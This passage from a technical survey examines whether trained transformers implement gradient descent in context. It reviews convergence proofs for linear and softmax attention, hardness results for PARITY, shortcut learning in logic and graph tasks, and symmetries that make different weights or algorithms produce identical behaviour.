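which is a gradient step with an arbitrary preconditioner. Training improves the preconditioner, but it doesn't have to discover the algorithm. A related analysis, *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), keeps separate query and key matrices and starts them at small multiples of the identity. In the limit it studies, training only rescales features along fixed directions.

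This seriously limits the convergence proofs, which use the special starting point to show that training reaches the minimum. Zhang and colleagues leave convergence from other random starting points to future work. The limitation doesn't affect the result of Mahankali and colleagues, which makes no assumption about the starting point. On their data, any layer that reaches the lowest loss takes a gradient step, wherever its training started.

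They also calculated how the trained layer behaves on new prompts. Training on prompts of length N sets the learning rate to a value suited to that length. A layer trained on prompts of 20 examples with five-dimensional inputs has a learning rate of 0.77. It keeps that rate on a prompt of a million examples, so its predictions there are about 23% too small. In general, the error for test prompts of length M is of order 1/M + 1/N², and the second term does not shrink as M grows.

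A change in the inputs causes larger errors. Suppose a layer trained on long prompts receives a long prompt whose inputs are all twice as large as in training. The variance is then four times as large, but the preconditioner still divides by the old variance, so the prediction is four times too large. Training on prompts with varied input distributions did not fix this in a single linear layer. Larger nonlinear transformers performed better in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, which suggests that they do something other than apply one fixed preconditioner.

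### Several layers

With more layers, the proofs become weaker or need more restrictions. Ahn and colleagues set most of the weights in each layer to zero and kept one trainable matrix, the preconditioner. Every setting of the weights then performs preconditioned gradient descent, so the theorems are about which preconditioners are best. For two layers with symmetric preconditioners and standard Gaussian inputs, at least one global minimum uses a separate step size for each coordinate.

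For more than two layers, their theorems describe critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. At one such point, every layer uses the inverse covariance of the inputs as preconditioner. When fewer weights are set to zero, another critical point corresponds to GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step. But a critical point need not be a minimum, as the case a = b = 0 shows, and training by gradient descent need not reach it. Mahankali and colleagues also point out that the proofs establish only that weights of this form can have an arbitrarily small gradient, not that any have a gradient of exactly zero. In an experiment with three layers, Ahn and colleagues found a loss close to 0 at these points, so they may well be global minima, though the theorems don't prove it.

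Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?*, proved that training converges by tying the weights. A looped transformer applies the same layer L times, so it has only one preconditioner A to learn. They also included a vector u that lets the layer depart from gradient descent. If prompts are long enough, every global minimum within this family has u = 0 and A close to the inverse covariance of the inputs.

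For the convergence proof, Gatmiry and colleagues fixed u at 0 and assumed inputs with identity covariance. Each loop then multiplies the remaining error by I − ΣA, where Σ is the covariance of the inputs in the prompt. With one-dimensional inputs and very long prompts, Σ is nearly 1 and the loss is (1 − a)²ᴸ. Its slope is zero only at a = 1, so gradient flow cannot stop elsewhere. They proved a version of this for matrices, showing that the gradient has at least a certain size as long as the loss is not too small.

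The guarantee is numerically weak. For two loops and five-dimensional inputs, it bounds the final loss by 40,960/√n. A network with A = 0, which always predicts zero, has a loss of 5, so the bound improves on it only for prompts with more than 67 million examples. At that length, a single gradient step leaves an error below one millionth.

*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) makes this comparison for general n, d and L. The loss that Gatmiry and colleagues could guarantee for many steps was never lower, in order of magnitude, than the loss of one step, which is about d²/n. This comparison concerns the proven bound; in Gatmiry and colleagues' experiments, looped models trained well on short prompts, and more loops gave a lower loss.

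Huang and colleagues then improved the bound by estimating more precisely how far the covariance of a random prompt differs from its average. Their version needs only somewhat more examples than dimensions, and the number of loops it needs grows as log d. The guaranteed loss is of order (L² d log² d / n)ᴸ, so it falls rapidly with more loops. They therefore prove that training converges to a solution in which several steps inside one forward pass beat a single step, although the layers are linear and share their weights.

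### Gradient steps across several forward passes

The main result of Huang and colleagues concerns chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate results and reads them back in. They changed the task so that the network outputs an estimate of the weight vector w instead of a label. Without chain of thought, a single linear layer can do no better than one gradient step, which leaves an error of order d when n is close to d.

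With chain of thought, the layer appends its estimate to the prompt and runs again. In the construction, each pass takes one gradient step, and about log d passes bring the error close to zero. Huang and colleagues proved that gradient flow reaches nearly the lowest loss, again from a structured start. At the start, the value and key-query blocks share eigenvectors and have bounded eigenvalues, and the irrelevant blocks are zero. One weight stays fixed throughout training.

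In this proof, each training sequence lists the estimates that gradient descent produces at successive steps, and the network learns to predict the next one. The proof therefore shows that a linear layer can learn to imitate gradient descent from demonstrations. The regression proofs above instead train the network only on the correct label.

At test time the network has to continue from its own estimates, so small errors could build up. Huang and colleagues proved that these errors remain under control, even when the input distribution differs from the one in training, as long as its variances lie safely between 0 and 2/η. Gradient descent with learning rate η converges within the same limits, so the trained network generalizes about as far as the algorithm does.

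### Training on the next token

Language models learn to predict the next token of a sequence, not the label of a query. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald et al., 2023) revisits the group's earlier conjecture that such training leads to gradient-based in-context learning. The paper supports the conjecture with experiments and a construction in which a linear transformer fits a temporary model to the sequence so far.

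In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked when training finds this construction. Each sequence follows the rule xₜ₊₁ = Wxₜ with a new W, a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are complex numbers of magnitude 1, so each coordinate rotates at its own rate. Each token already contains both the current element and the one before it, so the model needs no copying layer. The model is one linear attention layer with a causal mask, and the two relevant blocks of its weights start as multiples of the identity.

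Whether gradient flow converges to the construction depends on the first element, x₁. It converges if the coordinates of x₁ are independent and identically distributed with mean zero. The trained layer then estimates W with one gradient step on the squared error over the sequence so far, and uses the estimate to predict the next element.

The trained model can still predict poorly. When x₁ is Gaussian, the prediction in each coordinate averages only one fifth of the correct value, however long the sequence is. In a long sequence, the gradient step multiplies the correct value by the learning rate and by the squared size of that coordinate, which rotation never changes. The right learning rate therefore differs between sequences, but the weights can hold only one. Sequences with large values dominate the squared error and push the learned rate down to 1/(5σ²), where σ² is the variance of the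 coordinates.

In the regression task, by contrast, the inputs are independent draws, and their average square converges as the prompt grows. The problem also disappears for sequences if x₁ has a single nonzero entry of fixed size, because one learning rate then works for every sequence.

Zheng and colleagues also studied a case that violates their condition, in which every entry of x₁ equals 1. They proved that gradient flow then does not produce a layer that performs plain gradient descent. It did when they blocked all changes to the off-diagonal weights, so the result depends on that restriction. In simulations without the restriction, the trained matrices were dense with a strong diagonal, and they conjecture that the layer performs a form of preconditioned gradient descent. On data that met the condition, simulations from ordinary random weights gave the same test results as those from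 the special starting weights.

Many of these proofs merge several weight matrices into new variables in which the loss is easier to minimize. This is harmless in the single-layer regression proofs because some actual weights correspond to the minimum. *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (2025) treats a case where the minimum in the new variables may not correspond to any actual weights, in which case it gives only a lower bound on the loss.

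### Softmax attention

Recent work restores softmax, mostly in a single layer. One approach uses very long prompts. Softmax gives a token x a weight proportional to exp(x · q), where q is the transformed query. For Gaussian tokens with covariance Σ, this weighting shifts the average token from 0 to exactly Σq, which is linear in q. A softmax layer on an infinitely long prompt therefore computes the same function as a linear layer. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) uses this equivalence to extend Zhang and colleagues' convergence argument to softmax, and compares training on finite prompts with the infinite limit. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) uses the same property and extends the analysis to several layers.

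Several attention heads help with shorter prompts. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) finds that a trained multi-head softmax layer emulates one step of debiased gradient descent. This step approaches a plain gradient descent step as the context gets longer. The result fits the earlier calculation, in which two opposite heads together subtracted the average input.

In classification, softmax can make the match exact. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, considered labels of +1 and −1 and wrote each example as zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ. They used the exponential loss, which is the average of exp(−θ · zᵢ) for a weight vector θ. A softmax layer with scores −θ · zᵢ outputs

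Σᵢ zᵢ exp(−θ · zᵢ) / Σᵢ exp(−θ · zᵢ)

The numerator is proportional to the negative gradient and the denominator to the loss, so the layer takes a step of normalized gradient descent, in which the gradient is divided by the current loss.

Zhang and Cao trained one such layer to reproduce a step of ordinary gradient descent. All weights started at zero. Linear attention would be stuck there, but softmax attention with zero scores still averages the tokens, so the value matrix has a nonzero gradient. Symmetry reduces the training of both matrices to two numbers. With at least on the order of d² examples per prompt, these numbers converge at a steady rate to the values used in the construction.

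The trained layer takes normalized steps, although its teacher takes ordinary ones. Zhang and Cao suggest that transformers may discover algorithms that differ from the one supervising them. A less surprising explanation is that softmax always divides by the sum of its exponentials, so this layer cannot take the teacher's step, and training finds the nearest step available. The learned step size supports this explanation because it equals the teacher's learning rate multiplied by roughly the average loss, which offsets the division on a typical prompt.

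Zhang and Cao repeated the trained layer to get several steps. They proved that the resulting network classifies well on a broad range of input distributions, but they did not prove that training the whole network together would produce it.

Other convergence proofs concern learning a fixed function rather than an algorithm that works on the prompt. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn*, showed that a one-layer transformer can recover the parameters of various teacher models, such as a convolution layer with average pooling. The transformer's softmax attention depends only on token positions, and the teacher computes the same function for every input, so no in-context learning takes place.

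*Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2025) proves that gradient descent brings a softmax layer close to zero training loss on in-context learning of a broad class of smooth functions. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) covers a single layer that includes a feed-forward network. Proving that training reaches low loss is weaker than proving that it reaches a specific algorithm, unless another result shows that every minimum of the loss implements that algorithm.

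### The distance to ordinary transformers

An ordinary language model has dozens of softmax attention layers with separate weights, as well as feed-forward networks and LayerNorm. Developers train it from random weights on a finite amount of text. No theorem here that identifies a gradient-based algorithm covers this combination. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (November 2026) replaces the infinite supply of training tasks with a finite number, but it still analyses one linear attention layer with a merged key-query matrix.

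Ahn and colleagues defend the simplified setting by citing a study in which common training methods behaved much the same on linear transformers learning regression as on practical transformers learning language. That is a good reason to study training methods in the simplified setting, but much weaker evidence about which algorithm a language model learns, because the proofs derive the algorithm from the symmetry of Gaussian data and the few operations available to one layer.

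The table lists the main results that identify an algorithm. "None" under starting weights means the result concerns only the shape of the loss.

| Source | Architecture | Training data | Starting weights | Grade of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahankali and colleagues | One linear layer | Regression, standard Gaussian inputs | None | Every minimum: one gradient step |
| Ahn and colleagues | One linear layer | Regression, Gaussian inputs with any covariance | None | Global minimum: one preconditioned step |
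| Ahn and colleagues | Several linear layers, many weights set to zero | Regression, Gaussian inputs | None | Critical points only, apart from a restricted two-layer case |
| Zhang, Frei and Bartlett | One linear layer | Regression, Gaussian inputs, no noise | Small, already a preconditioned step | Convergence: one preconditioned step |
| Gatmiry and colleagues | One linear layer, looped | Regression, very long prompts | u fixed at 0 for convergence | Every minimum in a restricted family, and convergence: L preconditioned steps |
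| Huang and colleagues | One linear layer, looped | Regression, shorter prompts | Preconditioner of bounded size | Convergence, with a lower loss than one step |
| Huang and colleagues | One linear layer with chain of thought | Sequences of gradient descent estimates | Structured, one weight fixed | Convergence: one step per forward pass |
| Zheng and colleagues | One linear layer with causal mask | Sequences with xₜ₊₁ = Wxₜ | Multiples of the identity | Convergence: one step, if x₁ meets the condition |
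| Zhang and Cao | One softmax layer, looped after training | Classification, with a gradient descent teacher | Zero | Convergence: one normalized step |

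## Constructed solutions that training does not find

The convergence theorems for regression cover a few small networks that start from favourable weights. On other problems, researchers have written down weights that work, trained the same or a similar architecture on plenty of examples, and got a network that does something else. Most of these problems involve logic, bit strings or graphs, and training fails on them for different reasons.

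### A logic problem within BERT's reach

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, studied BERT, an early transformer language model, on SimpleLogic, a set of small deduction problems. Each problem lists facts, rules and a query in template English. Suppose the only fact is that Alice is kind, and the rules are "if kind, calm" and "if kind and calm, wise". One can find out whether Alice is wise by forward chaining, which means applying every rule whose conditions hold, adding the conclusions to the facts, and repeating. The first round proves "calm" and the second proves "wise", so the problem has depth 2. With enough rounds, forward chaining always gives the right answer.

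BERT can carry out forward chaining with weights written by hand. The first layer parses the text, and the later layers, which share the same weights, each apply the rules once. A 12-layer implementation solved every problem up to depth 10.

They then trained an ordinary BERT on problems of depth 0 to 6 from two random generators. The rule-first generator draws facts and rules, then computes whether the query follows. The label-first generator assigns which adjectives are true, then draws facts and rules consistent with those labels. Either generator can produce any problem in the set, and each supplied 560,000 problems, including those held back for testing. The table gives accuracy in percent, where random guessing would score 50.

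| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

Forward chaining works equally well on problems from either generator, so a network whose accuracy falls from 95.5% to 57.3% is not running it. A network trained on both generators together scored 95.6% at depth 6 on the mixture, but only 55.2% on a variant of the label-first problems with more alternative proofs.

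Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to statistical features, which are simple properties of a problem that correlate with its answer. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so queries tend to be provable more often when there are more rules. In the rule-first data, the answer is "true" for about half of the problems with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80. The number of facts correlates with the answer for the same reason. The average number of adjectives per rule does too, because a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one. These correlations follow from logic, so nearly any natural way of generating problems will produce them, though their strength varies between generators.

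To test this explanation, the researchers made a rule-first dataset in which the number of rules no longer predicted the answer, at least for problems with up to 80 rules. The original network's accuracy at depth 6 fell to 88.3% on this dataset, so it had been using the number of rules. A network trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on label-first problems of depth 6, compared with the original network's 57.3%, which recovers 10.8 of the 38.2 points that the original network lost on label-first problems. The researchers plausibly attribute the rest of the loss to other features, but they did not measure this.

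Removing the other features as well quickly becomes impractical. Among rule-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer "true". The share rises to 97.5% if the average rule length also falls in a narrow range, and to 99.1% if the problems also have exactly 58 rules. Balancing that last group alone would require generating at least 56 times as much data.

### PARITY and average sensitivity

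In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a two-layer softmax transformer that computes PARITY, the parity task from the first section, at every input length. According to Hahn and Rofin's *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), Chiang and Cholak also found that training did not reach such a solution in practice, and that a small change to one particular weight in the construction greatly increased the loss.

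The construction relies on two idealizations. It encodes the position of token i as i/n, which depends on the length n of the whole string. It also sets ε to 0 in LayerNorm, which normally divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Attention that averages over n tokens reduces the influence of one bit to about 1/n, and LayerNorm can restore it to full size only if ε is 0. With ε = 10⁻⁵, a common setting, LayerNorm turns entries of ±0.0001 into about ±0.03 instead of ±1.

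Hahn and Rofin trace the difficulty to a property of the function itself. Write the bits as +1 and −1. The sensitivity of a function f at a string x is

s(x, f) = ¼ Σᵢ |f(x) − f(x with bit i flipped)|²

If f also takes the values +1 and −1, s(x, f) is the number of single-bit flips that change the output. The average sensitivity is the mean of s(x, f) over all 2ⁿ strings. For three-bit strings, it is 3 for PARITY, because every flip changes the output. It is 1.5 for majority, because no flip changes the output for the two unanimous strings and two flips change it for each of the other six. For strings of length n, the average sensitivity is n for PARITY, about √n for majority, 1 for a function that returns the first bit, and 1/n for the mean of the bits.

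Their first theorem states what a transformer with H attention heads needs in order to compute a sensitive function:

C · E[Blowup(x)²] ≥ (average sensitivity)/√(n log n) − H/n

Blowup(x) is roughly the product, over the layers, of the largest factor by which LayerNorm scales up a token. C grows with the size of the weights. For PARITY, the right-hand side grows roughly as √n, so longer strings require larger weights or stronger scaling by LayerNorm. For the other three functions, the right-hand side stays bounded.

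The second theorem concerns the loss near such a solution. Change all the weights by a random vector of length ρ, leaving the position codes alone, and measure the average squared change in the output over all strings. This is the sharpness. For a network with outputs ±1, Hahn and Rofin prove that

lim(ρ→0) liminf(n→∞) sharpness ≥ liminf(n→∞) (average sensitivity)/n − L · exp(−Ω(d))

where L is the number of layers and d the width. The last term is negligible in a wide network, so the bound for PARITY is close to 1. A network that outputs 0 for every string would have the same squared error. The order of the limits matters. For any fixed change to the weights, however small, there are strings long enough that the changed network typically fails on them.

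The proof combines the two results. A sensitive network depends on strong scaling by LayerNorm, and a small random change to the weights usually destroys that scaling. Nearly all networks with weights close to those of a PARITY network therefore compute much less sensitive functions. PARITY networks are isolated in the space of weights and take up very little of its volume, so random starting weights rarely produce one.

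Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of one fixed length at a time, from 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY, but for the other functions it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. At length 25, the loss on PARITY stayed high for a long time, then dropped suddenly just as sharpness jumped.

These plots include only runs that converged, 39 of them at length 25, so training can learn PARITY on short strings. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns very long strings and the shape of the loss and does not determine which path training takes. The theorem also covers only transformers without a causal mask. It explains well why a solution for short strings rarely extends to longer ones, but it does not prove that training must fail at any given length.

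Intermediate steps remove the obstacle. If the network writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, each step depends only on the previous answer and one new bit. Each step's sensitivity therefore stays bounded, and in the experiments sharpness remained low even for strings of about 300 bits.

### PARITY constructions without the idealizations

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives a construction that avoids the questionable assumptions of earlier ones, which makes those assumptions a less likely explanation for why training fails. Its four-layer transformer uses softmax and no LayerNorm, works with or without a causal mask, and has position codes that don't depend on the length of the string.

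The network finds the parity by attending to one position. If the string contains k ones, the attention scores in the later layers peak at position k, where the stored value is +1 if k is even and −1 if k is odd. This method works directly only when k is neither zero nor too large a fraction of n. The first layer therefore splits the string into several parts and adds a one to each, and separate heads find the parity of each part.

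The position codes grow as i¹⁰ to make the peak sharp enough, reaching 10³⁰ at position 1,000. In the hardest cases, the layer has to separate scores that differ by order n⁶ but are sums of terms of order n⁹. At length 1,000, constants aside, this requires a precision of one part in a billion, which is more than the 32-bit format provides. The large position codes serve the purpose that LayerNorm serves in the 2022 construction.

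Hahn and Rofin's second theorem does not apply to the construction, because the theorem requires position codes of bounded size. Kozachinskiy and colleagues did not train any networks, so it is unknown whether training could find the construction.

A single layer provably cannot compute PARITY at all lengths. The output of one attention head is a ratio of two linear functions of the bits, and the rest of the layer turns such ratios into a fixed number of polynomial inequalities of fixed degree. A theorem by Daniel Kane limits the average sensitivity of functions of this kind to about √n, up to logarithmic factors, while PARITY has an average sensitivity of n. Training a single layer therefore fails because no suitable weights exist, while the difficulty with two or more layers is finding the weights that do.

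### A trivial language with a large vocabulary

Obstacles other than high sensitivity may also keep training from finding a solution. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) define SpamLang, a language in which every sequence repeats one symbol, so a model only has to copy the previous token to predict the next. They prove that suitable weights can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero for any vocabulary size, even if the final layer receives a vector with only two entries.

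A transformer with 106 million non-embedding parameters, trained on 41 million tokens of SpamLang, learned the language when the vocabulary was small. With 131,072 symbols, it did not converge properly at any learning rate tested, and its generated sequences contained many wrong symbols.

Godey and Artzi blame the output layer, which turns a vector of 576 entries into one score per symbol. During training, the error signal passes back through the same layer, which compresses 131,072 numbers into 576 and loses most of the signal. In several families of pretrained language models, they measured a loss of 95–99% of the signal's norm there.

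Part of the failure in this experiment may come from having less data per symbol. The number of training tokens stayed the same while the vocabulary grew, so the average symbol appeared about 40,000 times in the smallest language and 300 times in the largest. Godey and Artzi ran a separate experiment without this problem, training eight language models of about 2 billion parameters on the same text and varying only the width of the final bottleneck. The widest model reached the narrowest one's final loss with one sixteenth of the data. But a narrow bottleneck also limits which probabilities a model can express, so this experiment does not isolate the effect on training either.

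### Training data that favours the algorithm or the shortcut

In the toy regression network with two adjustable numbers, the training data determined whether the network took a gradient step or ignored its examples. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence in a harder task, in which the network receives a graph and must determine whether a path connects each pair of nodes.

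The input is the adjacency matrix A, with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and for each node paired with itself. The entry of A³ for two nodes is positive exactly when they are at most three steps apart, so a high enough power of A identifies all connected pairs. The analysis covers a simplified transformer that places each layer's output beside its input instead of adding the two, and replaces softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero. With the identity as its weight matrix, the first layer computes A³. The second cubes the result, and L layers reach pairs up to 3ᴸ steps apart. This limit is exact for nonnegative weights, since any choice of them makes the network fail on some graph whose farthest-apart connected nodes are 3ᴸ + 1 steps apart.

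An ordinary two-layer transformer trained on random graphs with 20 nodes got nearly every held-out graph entirely right. It got almost none entirely right when the graphs were made of two separate ten-node chains or two separate groups of ten fully connected nodes. Limited capacity doesn't explain these failures, because the longest path in a ten-node chain has nine steps, the most that two layers can handle.

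Ye and colleagues show that, under a symmetry assumption, the weights split into two parts. One part computes powers of A. The other ignores which nodes are connected to which and scores a pair by quantities such as the product of the two nodes' degrees (their numbers of neighbours). In a random graph, two nodes with many neighbours are usually connected. In the graph with two fully connected groups, every node has many neighbours, so this heuristic wrongly predicts connections between the groups.

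The training graphs determine which part grows. If two connected nodes are more than 3ᴸ steps apart, the powers of A cannot reveal the connection, and only the degree heuristic can lower the loss. Disconnected graphs penalize the heuristic because it predicts false connections in them. Ye and colleagues prove that the heuristic disappears if this penalty outweighs the benefit on distant pairs. The proof assumes nonnegative weights that already have the two-part form, although in their experiments networks approached that form without being constrained to it.

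The theory suggests leaving out training graphs with paths too long for the network. After training only on graphs with paths of at most nine steps, the ordinary two-layer transformer generalized to the two chains. But the limit can also be too low. A simplified one-layer network, which can handle three steps, failed on chains that needed three when its training graphs had paths of at most two. A small share of graphs with longer paths did no harm.

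Keeping the training data within the network's capacity was enough in the earlier task, but not in SimpleLogic. Every SimpleLogic training problem had a depth of at most 6, well within the 10 steps that BERT can perform, and the network still learned shortcuts.

### Compiled and trained graph networks

*Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) directly compares constructed and trained weights in graph attention networks, which resemble transformers except that each node attends only to its neighbours. The paper's compiler turns a short program into weights. One compiled network runs Bellman-Ford, a standard shortest-path algorithm, with about 500 parameters and four numbers per node: its distance from the start, whether the search has reached it, the previous node on its path, and its own label.

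Networks were trained on three algorithms and tested on larger graphs than those in training. Average accuracy was 95% for breadth-first search, which explores all neighbours at once, 87% for Bellman-Ford, and 12% for depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before going back. On graphs of the sizes used in training, the networks scored about 99% on depth-first search too.

Depth-first search takes more steps and has more to keep track of, so Saldyt and Kambhampati controlled for both. Accuracy stayed at 93% when they made breadth-first search visit one neighbour at a time, and at 12% when they simplified the intermediate steps the network had to predict in depth-first search. They conclude that training finds parallel algorithms more easily than sequential ones. But their compiled programs are for breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford, so the low score on depth-first search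 is weaker evidence of a gap between what the architecture can do and what it learns. The score may be low partly because the architecture represents depth-first search poorly.

In the two successful cases, the trained networks' attention matched the compiled algorithm only roughly in the first steps and then diverged, and the networks predicted the algorithm's intermediate steps well only early on. Across networks, accuracy was not strongly related to how closely the internals followed the algorithm. A network can therefore solve most instances of a problem without running the textbook algorithm, even when weights that implement it exist.

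A network that starts from the constructed solution can still lose it during training. Saldyt and Kambhampati report that Zhang and colleagues' hand-built logic network moved away from the correct solution when trained further. Their own compiled networks sometimes did the same, depending on the random order of the training data.

### Two attempts at a general theory

These experiments each concern particular tasks and training runs. In *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) present a more general result, a theorem about what gradient descent can learn. The task is predicting the majority of k bits out of d, where k is a fixed fraction of d and the learner doesn't know which k bits count. They state that no differentiable model can learn this in a polynomial number of gradient steps, and that its mean squared error stays close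 to 1, the error of always answering 0.

The theorem cannot be right as stated. Suppose the target is the majority of a hidden half of the d bits. When d is large, the majority of all d bits agrees with the target about 75% of the time. An untrained model that outputs +½ or −½, with the sign of the overall majority, therefore has a mean squared error of about 0.75.

The mistake comes from adapting a proof by Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki about parity. The parities of two different sets of bits are uncorrelated on random strings, even if the sets overlap. Chen and colleagues assume the same of majorities, but the majorities of two random sets that each contain half of the bits agree about two thirds of the time, because the sets share about half of their members. The proof also gives the learner an altered gradient, which hides the true one whenever it differs much from the average over all possible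 hidden sets, which is when it would reveal which bits count. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, transformers learned the ordinary majority function, in which all bits count.

By contrast, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, use constructions to show that some tasks are learnable. They consider programs in C-RASP, a small language of counting and comparison that compiles into transformers. One such program checks whether parentheses balance. A large transformer contains the compiled program if M of its weights have the right values, regardless of the others. If each weight can take Q values, a transformer with randomly chosen weights contains the program with probability at least Q⁻ᴹ.

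Now suppose a learner picks random weights again and again until a network fits all N training examples. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the result has an error below ε on new data if

N ≥ (1/ε)(M log Q + 3 log(2/δ))

M grows in proportion to the large network's width, while the network's total number of weights grows as the width squared, so the bound is much better than one based on that number.

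The bound limits the number of examples but not the computing time. With M = 1,000 and Q = 16, the guaranteed probability of drawing a suitable network is about 10⁻¹²⁰⁰, so the proof gives no reason to expect the search to finish. Gradient descent searches differently, and the theorem does not predict where it ends up. Unlike an existence proof alone, the theorem gives a measure of how much of the weight space a construction occupies. Hahn and Rofin's result also concerns this volume and points to functions for which it is small.

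### Does the analogy hold for gradient descent?

Anyone who infers from the existence of suitable weights that trained transformers run gradient descent has to explain why the same inference fails for SimpleLogic. The cases are closely parallel, since the SimpleLogic construction fits the architecture that the researchers trained, and they had ample data. So the existence of weights that implement an algorithm does not establish that a trained model uses it.

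It doesn't follow that gradient descent is hard to learn, because a gradient step can have low sensitivity. In a simple case, there are N examples whose inputs and labels are all +1 or −1, the starting weight is 0 and the learning rate is 1. After one step, the prediction is (1/N) Σ yᵢ xᵢ x_query, which here is also the exact least-squares prediction. Flipping one label changes it by 2/N. By Hahn and Rofin's formula, its sensitivity to the labels is 1/N, the same as for the mean of N bits and N² times lower than for PARITY. Least squares can be much more sensitive when the inputs nearly line up, because the solution then divides by small numbers, but typical random regression problems don't have such inputs.

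Low sensitivity removes only one obstacle to training. SpamLang has low sensitivity too, but training still failed on it when the vocabulary was large. On regression, Liu and colleagues found that standard training produced much larger errors than weights they had constructed for the same type of network.

Shortcuts are also possible in regression, but they are of a different kind. The labels in a typical regression experiment depend on a new random weight vector in each prompt, so no simple count predicts them the way the number of rules predicts an answer in SimpleLogic. However, the input distribution stays the same across prompts, and training fits the preconditioner of a linear layer to it.

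## Many weight settings and many algorithms fit the same behaviour

Even if training does lead to a gradient step, researchers still have to identify it in the trained network. Two networks can compute the same function with very different weights, but a comparison with constructed weights can allow for this. A more serious difficulty is that different algorithms can give the same answers on every prompt in a test.

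### Different weights, same function

Call the key, query, value and projection matrices K, Q, V and P. In linear self-attention, the update to token eⱼ is

P V (Σᵢ eᵢ eᵢᵀ) KᵀQ eⱼ

The four matrices appear only in the products PV and KᵀQ. For any invertible matrix A, one can replace K with AᵀK and Q with A⁻¹Q without changing the second product:

(AᵀK)ᵀ (A⁻¹Q) = Kᵀ A A⁻¹ Q = KᵀQ

Similarly, one can replace P with PB and V with B⁻¹V for any invertible B without changing the layer's output. Both changes also preserve the output with softmax, because the scores depend only on KᵀQ and the layer averages the values before it projects them.

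In linear attention, multiplying PV by a number s and dividing KᵀQ by s also leaves the update the same, as von Oswald and colleagues point out. This does not work with softmax, because rescaling the scores changes the proportions. The number s can be negative, so two equivalent linear layers can have opposite signs in every entry of both products.

Most of the experiments by von Oswald and colleagues used ten-dimensional inputs and a single label, so each token had 11 entries and each matrix was 11×11. A and B then have 121 free entries each, which together account for half of the layer's 484 weights. The scale factor s adds one more degree of freedom.

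Any comparison of weights therefore has to use the products KᵀQ and PV. Von Oswald and colleagues divided KᵀQ by the mean of its diagonal entries and multiplied PV by the same number, which removes the scale factor.

In a single layer, even the products PV and KᵀQ contain entries that don't affect the prediction. The prediction is read from the label entry, so only the last row of PV matters. The query token's label starts at 0, so the last column of KᵀQ has no effect. That leaves 11 + 110 = 121 numbers that matter. If the layer takes an exact gradient step on every prompt, and the inputs have at least two dimensions, its predictions determine these numbers up to the scale factor. This is because each example contributes its label times the dot product of its input with the query input. Both factors are linear expressions, and such a product factors in only one way.

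In deeper networks, more weight settings produce the same behaviour. If one layer halves the size of the inputs it passes on, the next can compensate with larger weights. Von Oswald and colleagues found that their simple correction worked only for some random starting points when each layer had its own weights. Swapping attention heads within a layer also leaves the behaviour unchanged, because the layer only adds up their outputs. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) gives an example involving the embedding, which turns a prompt into token vectors. One embedding stores two numbers, a and b, and another stores a and a + b. A linear attention layer that subtracts one entry from the other produces the same output from the second embedding as a simpler layer does from the first.

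Equivalent weight settings give the same predictions on every prompt, so a mismatch in the raw matrices, or in how many of their entries are near zero, doesn't show that a network isn't taking gradient steps.

### Different algorithms, same answers

With the learning rate raised to 0.4, one gradient step from zero on the earlier examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) gives the weight (0.4/2)(2·1 + 4·2) = 2, which is the least-squares answer. On the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), the same step gives (0.4/2)(2·1 + 6·3) = 4, while least squares still gives 2. The table shows three more prompts.

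| Examples | One gradient step, learning rate 0.4 | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (2, 4) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 3), (2, 6) | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1), (2, 5) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| (1, 2), (3, 6) | 4 | 2 |
| (0.5, 1), (1, 2) | 0.5 | 2 |

The gradient step multiplies the average of xy by 0.4, while least squares divides it by the average of x². The two give the same result whenever the average of x² is 2.5, as it is for inputs 1 and 2, whatever the labels are. Even a million test prompts with those inputs and different labels would not show which of the two algorithms a network runs.

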